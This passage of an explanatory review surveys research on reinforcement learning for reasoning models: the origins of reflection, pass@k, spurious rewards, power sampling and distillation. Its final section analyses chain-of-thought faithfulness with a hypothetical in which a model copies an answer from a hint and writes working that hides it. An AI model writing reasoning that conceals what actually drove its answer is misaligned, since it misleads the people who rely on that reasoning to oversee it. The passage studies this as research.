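| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | under 0.01 → 0 | 16.9% → 76.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating R1's traces | under 0.01 → 3.25 | 35.8% → 89.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Later base training, with reasoning traces | 0.04 → 4.03 | 0.1% → 35.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3% → 84.9% |

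Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that did not use the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word's frequency stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began using the word after they were fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

The exception among the 18 runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" only once in 434,190 tokens before reinforcement learning. Afterward, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times higher, and the model mostly used the word to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's original training included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic text. Reinforcement learning can therefore occasionally turn an extremely rare word into a regular one.

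A model can also reflect without writing "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote it only four times in about 2.4 million tokens, yet Hu and colleagues, who trained the model, had reported increasing reflection, judging by expressions such as "recheck" and "alternatively". Kou and colleagues found, however, that the other openers they looked for, such as "hmm" and "hold on", had not replaced "wait". Their results are clearer evidence of where the word "wait" came from than of where reflection came from.

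When a base model already uses the word "Wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on its frequency depends on the training recipe. The developers' runs for Olmo 3 and MiMo increased it. Kou and colleagues trained the same Olmo base for 400 steps with their version of GRPO, which slightly reduced it. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces full of "Wait", which brought the rate to 7.5 per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then removed the word completely while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The same thing happened when they allowed longer responses, so the length limit was not the cause.

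Kou and colleagues also tested whether Olmo 3 used "wait" at the right moments. They gave it the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error added, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model raised false alarms somewhat more often, but it got much better at responding to real errors. Olmo 3 had learned the word from its training text, and reinforcement learning improved when it used it.

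### The Countdown experiment

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing habits, a model without those habits should benefit less. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) with Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge but usually takes several attempts.

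The researchers trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' responses: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. The Qwen base model showed all four more often than Llama. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose along with its use of checking and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

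This comparison does not prove that the behaviours caused Qwen's success, because the two models differ in many other ways. So before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught Llama the behaviours by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen when the solutions included backtracking. It did equally well when the solutions showed the same behaviours but all had wrong answers. Llama had apparently needed to learn how to search for a solution, and reinforcement learning could then reward the searches that succeeded.

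Two controls tested whether longer responses alone could explain the improvement. One used examples with an empty chain of thought, and the other filled the chain with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real examples. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% in both cases. These controls rule out length alone as the explanation, but they don't rule out other things Llama might have learned from a stronger model's text.

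In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues made the change during base training. They found that checking and backtracking were rare even in web text selected for mathematics. They collected documents that contained the four behaviours and others that contained almost none, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After further training on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, Llama improved through reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen, but it improved little after the same amount of training on the second set. Qwen's writing style cannot explain the difference, because a Qwen model rewrote both sets.

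After Llama had seen examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. The reward depended on the answer and not on the method, so this is good evidence against Kambhampati's suggestion that such a reward teaches nothing about process.

GPT-4o-mini identified the behaviours in these experiments, and model judges can be unreliable at this. Kou and colleagues compared two judges with expert labels on 60 sentences from Olmo 3. The experts' labels showed real revisions rising from 1.3% to 15.9% over reinforcement learning. One judge's labels followed this rise, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. Gandhi and colleagues' counts may contain similar errors, but their accuracy results do not depend on a judge and are the main evidence for their argument.

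Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, provide a partial check with the similar "24 game", where the player must make 24 from four numbers. They used instruction-tuned versions of the same two models. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen to 48% and Llama to 21%, a gap similar to the one in Countdown. When they added worked examples to half of the prompts at the start of training and gradually removed them, Qwen reached 61%, but Llama reached only 22%.

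So examples do not always help Llama. This may be because Agashe and colleagues put the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and did not select them for backtracking. Llama was not generally bad at learning from rewards. It beat Qwen by 80% to 53% at sorting words alphabetically and by 96% to 51% at spelling words backwards. Both tasks can be done by a direct procedure without search, which fits the idea that Llama's specific weakness was not trying again after a failed attempt.

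### Sudden growth

Qwen's responses to Countdown became noticeably longer and more accurate around training step 30. Hu and colleagues saw a similar change in their run. R1-Zero's use of "wait" also jumped, but DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length at almost the same time.

A behaviour can also spread suddenly without any abrupt change in how the model learns. Suppose a model checks its work with probability $p$, and checking raises its chance of success by a fixed amount $\Delta$. The average reward then grows by $\Delta$ times the increase in $p$. In the simplest case, a single parameter controls $p$ through the usual S-shaped function, and following the policy gradient gives

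$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \Delta\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $t$ is training time. When $p$ is small, growth is extremely slow, because the model rarely checks its work and so has few successes from checking to reinforce. If going from 10% to 90% takes 100 updates, the earlier stages take much longer:

| Share of responses with checking | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | about 3,400 |
| 1% to 10% | about 360 |
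| 10% to 90% | 100 |

On a graph of the whole run, checking would seem to appear suddenly, although the model had done it from the start and the learning rule had never changed. Real training is much messier, since behaviours share parameters and their benefits change as the model improves. But the calculation shows why a sudden rise is weak evidence that a behaviour is new. It also suggests why a small difference between base models can matter so much. After 250 steps, a behaviour that started at 0.1% may still be rare, while one that started at 10% may have become dominant.

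### Gains from random and wrong rewards

This explanation assumes that the reward favours behaviours that lead to correct answers. Shao and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on that assumption for some models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) summarises their finding that models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even when the rewards were random or incorrect.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three of these rewards. One gives each response a 1 or a 0 at random, with equal probability. Another reverses the correct reward, so it rewards only wrong answers. A third rewards responses that match wrong answers the model had chosen by majority vote.

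These gains have not carried over reliably to other model families. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, collapsed when 30% of its rewards were wrong. Agashe and colleagues included Llama in their experiments partly to control for Qwen's unusual training behaviour.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the unreliable results to contamination, meaning the models had already seen the test questions during their original training. Reinforcement learning might then make the model recall answers instead of working them out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for this recall inside the model and reports layers that switch it from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to solve the question would show the same change.

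*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers an explanation that does not rely on contamination. Random rewards favour no response on average, so simple updates would have no consistent direction. But GRPO clips its updates, and the paper finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probabilities. If training concentrates probability on answers that were already likely, and most of those are correct, accuracy can rise without the model learning anything about correctness.

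The authors believe their training data was uncontaminated because none of their datasets is listed as a source for Qwen2.5-Math. This makes their explanation more plausible, but the model could still have been trained on copies from elsewhere on the web. The list also provides little evidence about whether the test questions were in the model's training data.

The prompt format may also explain part of the gains. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when given only the question, 50.6% with Qwen's own template, and 0.0% with R1-Zero's template. They conclude that an unsuitable template can destroy an ability that reinforcement learning then restores. Any update that returned the model to its usual way of answering would look like a large improvement in reasoning, even if the reward were meaningless.

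Each of these explanations may account for some of the effect, so a rise in accuracy and reflection in a Qwen mathematics model does not prove that the reward selected for reflection. They cast less doubt on R1-Zero's results, because it started from a different base model and did well on a contest held after its training data ended. Correct rewards can also teach models something. GRPO raised Qwen's accuracy from 1% to 53% on Agashe and colleagues' word-sorting task, which a model could hardly have memorised because the words were randomly generated.

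### Whether reflection changes the answer

Reflection might grow during training because it helps the model reach correct answers, or it might grow alongside something else that helps. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reflection changes an answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including an updated R1. They used a language model to find each point where the chain of thought reached an answer, and counted the text between one answer and the next as reflection. People checked a sample of the language model's extractions and judged 94% of them correct.

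More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where it would have been more useful.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. If reflection raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 83%, it has corrected 15% of the wrong first answers, which may be worth the extra tokens. Kang and colleagues' method also misses corrections made before the first answer, since a model that fixes a bad step halfway through would be counted as right on its first try.

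*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) counted reflections throughout the chain and judged about 30% to 40% of them valid, and R1 had the highest share. Models can find mistakes in some settings. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports a test in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could often identify the exact step where researchers had inserted an error in a simple calculation. But the researchers had asked it to look for a mistake, which is easier than deciding when to check.

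The evidence is mixed on whether reflection makes R1-Zero itself more accurate. Liu and colleagues took questions on which it sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others. Reflection may still have helped on those questions, since a model may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly, but it is not a reliable sign that the answer is right.

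Reflection may also be more valuable in training than in the final response. Kang and colleagues took reasoning traces that reached the correct answer many times and cut them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned models on each set, using equal amounts of text. The models trained on traces with six answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one, even though their training data covered only half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces exposed the models to several ways of approaching the same problem.

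### The sense in which reflection emerged

R1-Zero's base model already reflected, so the behaviour was not new. Whether it emerged suddenly is uncertain, since the clearest jump in the use of "wait" came with a change to the length limit, and gradual learning can look sudden anyway. Reflection was untaught only in the reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek never rewarded R1-Zero for reflecting or gave it supervised examples of reflection, yet the behaviour became much more common. However, the base model had already learned to imitate text that contained reflection.

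Reinforcement learning still has a substantial role. The Countdown and Olmo experiments suggest that it can make useful habits more common, weaken others, and make a model better at detecting when something has gone wrong. A stronger test of whether it can create reflection would need a large base model trained on text that contains almost no reflection. Such models may be getting harder to find, since all four base models that Kou and colleagues tested from the newer Qwen3.5 family already wrote "wait".

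## Whether training adds new ability or makes existing ability reliable

R1-Zero's base model could already reflect, and reinforcement learning made it reflect more often. Training may improve problem solving in a similar way. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the trained model solves it every time, accuracy on that problem rises from 1% to 100%, even though the base model could already solve it. Average accuracy doesn't show whether training had this effect or taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

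### Pass@k

Researchers try to distinguish new ability from more reliable use of existing ability by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 attempts at a problem all fail is $0.99^{256}$, or about 8%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. A trained model that always solves 70 of the problems and never solves the other 30 scores 70% on both measures. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model overtakes it at about 120 attempts per problem.

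To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 256 sampled answers are correct, pass@128 is about 75%. When $k$ equals the number of samples $n$, the formula gives 1 for any problem with at least one correct answer, so a single sample can decide the result. Scores at the largest $k$ therefore call for some caution, and they are the subject of much of the dispute.

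### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR at large values of k. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six problem sets ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. The paper also tested programming and questions about images, using starting models that had already been fine-tuned.

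The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. On the AIME, even a trained model's lead of nearly 30 points disappeared as k grew.

The results on individual problems follow the same pattern. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

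Yue and colleagues also checked by hand whether the base models were just guessing. They read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the AIME, the base model had a valid chain for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

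They conclude that current RLVR makes correct responses more likely without adding new reasoning, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. As further evidence, they found that the base model gave the trained model's responses high probabilities, similar to those it gave its own most typical responses. They tested this on only two problems, which isn't enough to show that it is true of all the trained model's reasoning.

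The evidence for the narrowing is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and measured it at several points:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
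| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@256 had hardly changed, and on MATH-500 it was slightly higher. Five other algorithms gave similar results, and two or three of them matched or beat the base model on the new problems too. The clearest loss came with longer training, when pass@256 fell by three points even on the training problems, so the model had lost some rare solutions to them.

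A likely reason is that rare solutions get little reinforcement. Yue and colleagues sampled only eight responses per question, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time would usually yield no correct response to reinforce. Updates from other problems keep changing the model's probabilities and can make the rare solution even less likely. Sampling 32 responses per question improved pass@128. Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's variety, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

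Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later found something closer to a tie. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from four years. They drew 512 answers per problem, so their estimates for k = 256 depend less on single samples.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
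| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |

The 8-billion-parameter base model finished 1.5 points ahead. The finding that base models catch up is therefore fairly robust, but whether they then pull ahead depends on the model and the training.

### Sampling the base model differently

If reinforcement learning only shifts probability towards responses that the base model already favours, a better way of sampling the base model should give similar results without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*.

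The usual way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature, which makes sampling prefer the more probable tokens more strongly at each step. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, instead favours the more probable whole responses. It aims to produce a response $y$ with a probability proportional to $p(y)^{\alpha}$, where $p(y)$ is the response's probability under the base model. They set $\alpha$ to 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

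Low-temperature sampling and power sampling can favour different openings. Suppose one opening leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each. With the same exponent, low-temperature sampling chooses the second opening 84% of the time, because its total probability is 0.6. Power sampling chooses the first 61% of the time, because it leads to the most probable single response.

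Exact power sampling would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses, which is impossible in practice. Karan and Du approximate it with repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program accepts or rejects the new version, according to how probable each version is under the base model and how likely the rewriting was to produce it.
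4. After ten such rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

Power sampling does not use the correct answers. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, while GRPO reached 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO scored 53.7%, but the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. Power sampling's pass@k on MATH-500 was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1. It generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

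Lowering the temperature, without power sampling, was enough to produce much of this gain. It raised the MATH-500 score to 69.0%, about two thirds of the way from the base model's score to GRPO's. This result, like Liu and colleagues' tests of prompt templates, shows that a poor setup can easily make a base model look weaker than it is.

Power sampling helped much less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, and it solved 9.6% of the 2024 AIME and 13.8% of the 2025 AIME. Always choosing the most probable token solved 16.7% and 13.3%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 23.1% and 22.9%. Power sampling also produced more repetitive text and more responses without a final answer. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that power sampling beats low-temperature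 sampling only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well.

On hard problems, reinforcement learning does more than make the base model's likely outputs more likely. To find what it adds, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone.

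Some of the improvement came from the first word, which was nearly always "Alright" in the trained model's responses. Forcing the base model to start the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Using the base model's top choice wherever the two models differed brought this to 14.7%. The remaining gain depended on the specific tokens the trained model chose, and about three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful responses were ordinary changes of wording. Reinforcement learning apparently improved the model's choices at a few points, and the base model could usually continue from there.

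The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be due to chance, but the lead over the trained model is less likely to be. The lead over the trained model suggests that a model could keep most of the accuracy gained in training while losing fewer rare solutions.

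### Correct answers by luck

When k is large, a model can get credit for a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. A model that can rule out most of the numbers needs far fewer guesses for the same chance.

Wen, Liu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore propose a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K responses has both a correct answer and an accurate, complete chain of thought. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the chains and checked its reliability by hand. A Qwen2.5-32B model trained with DAPO scored higher on this measure than its base model at every K they tested, up to 1,024.

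Guessing probably does not explain the whole crossover, though it is a fair objection to using pass@k alone on the AIME. Yue and colleagues found valid chains of reasoning for most of the hard problems they checked. They also removed 12 AIME problems, mainly ones the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and saw a similar trend on the rest. Base models also caught up on programming problems, which are much harder to get right by luck, although Wen and colleagues cite another team that found its trained model kept its advantage on a newer programming test. Because the reasoning had to be complete, the model used as a judge may also have marked down base models for sound but abbreviated solutions.

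Wen and colleagues also prove that, with large enough groups, GRPO favours correct chains of thought if they reach the right answer more often than incorrect chains do. The theorem explains how training makes reasoning more reliable, but it does not show that training can solve problems for which the base model has no valid solution.

### Problems the starting model never solved

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most reinforcement learning runs are too short and too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argues that earlier experiments often covered a single subject and stopped before the model had time to explore. Its training method uses more steps and more varied tasks, and periodically resets the reference model. The paper reports that the trained model solved some problems that its starting model never solved, even with many attempts. It also acknowledges some loss in pass@k,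 as Wen and colleagues note.

The practical guide *What Broke & Why* describes how its developers checked for new ability before starting a long reinforcement learning run they had planned. They compared their base and trained models on 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20 and the trained model 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, so the developers cancelled the long run. A difference of one problem is weak evidence that training lost any ability, and the developers acknowledge that they did not test a method like ProRL. Cancelling the run may still have been sensible on a limited budget.

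New ability is hard to detect on common benchmarks because many base models, given 1,024 attempts, can solve almost every problem in MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from about 54,000 school-level competition problems. They kept problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had failed 16 times, but to guard against wrong answer keys, they required that at least one of two stronger models could solve each one. They sampled 1,024 answers per problem from each of 21 smaller models. The final set has 181 problems that at least one of these models never solved, including a core of 41 that none of the 11 models they classed as base models solved.

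With this test, researchers can check whether a trained model solves the problems that its starting model failed. ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model and two others trained by reinforcement learning solved few of these problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the training did not substantially extend what these models could do.

Counting every problem a trained model solves as an extension of ability overstates the effect of training, because an unchanged model could solve some of those problems in a second set of attempts. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, it has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row and a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. This error inflates the trained models' results, so the finding that they did poorly is more convincing. Still, the experiment covered small models, and larger ones may have more partial solutions for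 training to build on.

### When gains go beyond the base model

A problem that looks new to a researcher may be common in the base model's training text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by controlling all of their models' training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them further with GRPO on problems of various lengths. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted a solution as correct only if every step matched the known solution.

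On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. This is the pattern that Yang Yue and colleagues found in real models. On longer problems, the result depended on what the model practised:

| Problems used in reinforcement learning | Base model's ability | Effect on pass@128 for longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 operations | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | Little or no gain |
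| 11 to 14 operations | Solves some within 128 attempts | Consistent gains, up to 42% |
| 17 to 20 operations | Almost never succeeds | Little or no gain |

Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also helped with problems of 15 to 20, which the base model could hardly ever solve. This may be because making familiar steps more reliable can make much longer problems solvable. Suppose a problem takes 18 steps and the model gets each step right 60% of the time. It then solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, and its pass@128 is about 1%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 15% of the time, and its pass@128 is nearly 100%.

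The model still needed some earlier exposure to a setting before reinforcement learning could transfer a skill to it. In another experiment, the researchers wrote problems with the same structure in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the base model's training data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. When simple two-operation problems in that setting made up 1% of the data, the model could learn to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations.

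Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this reconciles the conflicting results, because reinforcement learning adds little coverage on standard mathematics, which base models have already been trained on heavily, and more on tasks just beyond what they can do. The explanation is convincing for these small models but harder to test on real ones, whose training text is large and varied. Room for improvement also does not guarantee that training will help. Qwen2.5-7B failed about 30% of Yue and colleagues' new problems even with 256 attempts, and ordinary training did not reduce that share.

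### Curriculum training with a teacher

Curriculum training chooses problems to suit the model's current ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used it to extend what models could solve within 256 attempts. They repeated the following steps three times:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first success.
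2. Have a teacher model write solutions for a few problems that the current model solves only after more than 32 attempts, or not at all, and fine-tune the model on them.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that is difficult but still produces some successes.

Each round used 20 to 43 teacher solutions. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training. Ordinary RLVR lowered this average by 0.5 points. The number of test problems that stayed unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350, counting each model's failures separately.

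The method gives the model a first success to learn from when all its own attempts fail, which reinforcement learning alone cannot do. But the experiment did not include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The teacher's prompt asked for self-checks and alternative methods, which could have helped on many problems besides the ones the teacher solved.

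The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured even the base version of that model at 76.0%. A tight limit on response length or an unsuitable prompt could cause such a difference, in which case some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected way. Ordinary RLVR also raised this model's pass@256 on all three tests, and on two of them by more than the curriculum did. The results make it plausible that a little outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but they need repeating with stronger baselines.

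### Distillation

Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, so it relies much more heavily on outside help than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from R1. The distilled model had a clearly higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested, whereas a version trained by reinforcement learning lost its advantage over the base model as k increased.

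Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model writes, whereas distillation can teach steps that the student would almost never have taken. In the *MATH-Beyond* tests, the chat versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did better than the models trained by reinforcement learning. Alibaba had trained them largely by distillation from bigger models, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that they may have done better simply because their training data was closer to the test problems.

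DeepSeek compared direct reinforcement learning with distillation on Qwen2.5-32B. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better and costs less for smaller models, but that going beyond the strongest existing models may still require powerful base models and more reinforcement learning. These figures measure average accuracy, so they do not show whether the distilled model could solve more problems given many attempts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model did about equally well with the two methods, so the gap is not universal.

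Distillation can give a student model solutions that it was very unlikely to find itself, but this does not explain where the teacher's ability came from. The teacher, R1, was trained from a much larger base model using both supervised examples and reinforcement learning. Perhaps that base model could already produce most of R1's solutions occasionally. If so, reinforcement learning made them reliable in R1, and distillation passed them to smaller models for which they were new.

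### Open mathematical problems

By 2026, leading reasoning models had helped to solve some open mathematical problems, including some posed by Paul Erdős. These results show that the models can produce mathematics that was not in their training text. They are stronger evidence than contest scores because a model could not have memorised a solution if nobody had published one, and a complete proof is almost impossible to write by luck.

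Solutions to open problems do not show which part of a system's training made them possible. A base model can also write text that nobody has written before, so the novelty of a proof is not enough to credit reinforcement learning. The systems that solve open problems have usually had supervised training as well, and they may use software tools or make many attempts. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts, and check its proofs just as carefully. The leading companies generally do not release their base models, so outside researchers cannot run this test.

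Even failure by the base model would not settle whether reinforcement learning added the ability. If the base model found no proof in 10,000 attempts, its chance of success on each attempt could still be one in 50,000. The later supervised training could also have supplied the missing step. A convincing experiment would need models from every stage of training, like those Ettinger and colleagues released for Olmo 3, at a scale where the final model can solve open problems.

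### What counts as new

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates two effects of training. Training improves efficiency when the base model can already solve a problem and the trained model solves it more often. It expands capability when the trained model can solve a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts.

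The second definition is clear but too strict to be useful here. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unrestricted sampling it will eventually write any response of finite length. By that standard, no training could expand a model's capability, whether through distillation or reinforcement learning. Many sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, but then what counts as new depends on the setting. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, and argue for judging models on a realistic number of attempts.

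People can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable, because they allow the base model different numbers of attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 100,000 to one in two. Someone who allows 256 attempts will call this a new ability, because the base model had less than a 0.3% chance of solving the problem in that many, while someone who allows a million will call it greater reliability.

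Other parts of the dispute are empirical and do not depend on what "new" means. Experiments can measure how many problems each model solves with a fixed number of attempts, how often the reasoning is valid, and how these numbers change with longer training or different problems.

The difference matters more in practice when the user cannot recognise a correct answer. A base model that succeeds once in 100 attempts can be useful, though expensive, if the user can reliably check its answers. A user who can't check them cannot pick out the correct one, and so needs a model that gives the correct answer nearly every time.

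## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

When a correct answer follows a tidy solution, it is natural to assume that the solution led to it. But a model can reach an answer some other way and write a solution anyway. Four properties of a chain of thought are easy to confuse here:

- **Valid:** each step follows from what came before.
- **Causally important:** changing or removing the chain would change the answer.
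- **Faithful:** the chain reports what drove the answer.
- **Readable:** a person can follow it.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, which is 408, and some prompts also contain a note suggesting an answer.

| What the model does | Valid | Causally important | Faithful | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 408 from the note, but writes 340 + 68 = 408 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Has no note, miscalculates 17 × 20 as 350, and answers 350 + 68 = 418 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
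| Has no note and works out 408 in a private shorthand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sees 418 in the note, adjusts its working to fit, and takes its answer from the working | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last case the working does produce the answer, but the note shaped the working and the chain never mentions it.

### What a reward on the answer leaves open

An outcome reward does not directly ensure any of these properties. It favours valid steps and reliance on the chain only where they raise accuracy. A model that copies 408 from the note receives the same reward whether or not it mentions the note. The reward also gives no credit for readability, as R1-Zero's mixing of languages showed.

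The main counter-argument is that a transformer can do only a limited amount of serial computation per token, so it needs written steps to solve hard problems. Training on such problems should therefore favour chains of thought that the model uses to reach its answer.

This argument supports causal importance well, but it supports the other properties much less. A chain can contain all the necessary arithmetic and still omit why the model chose its approach. The argument also doesn't apply to problems the model can solve without writing anything, and a stronger model can solve more of those.

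### Cutting the chain short

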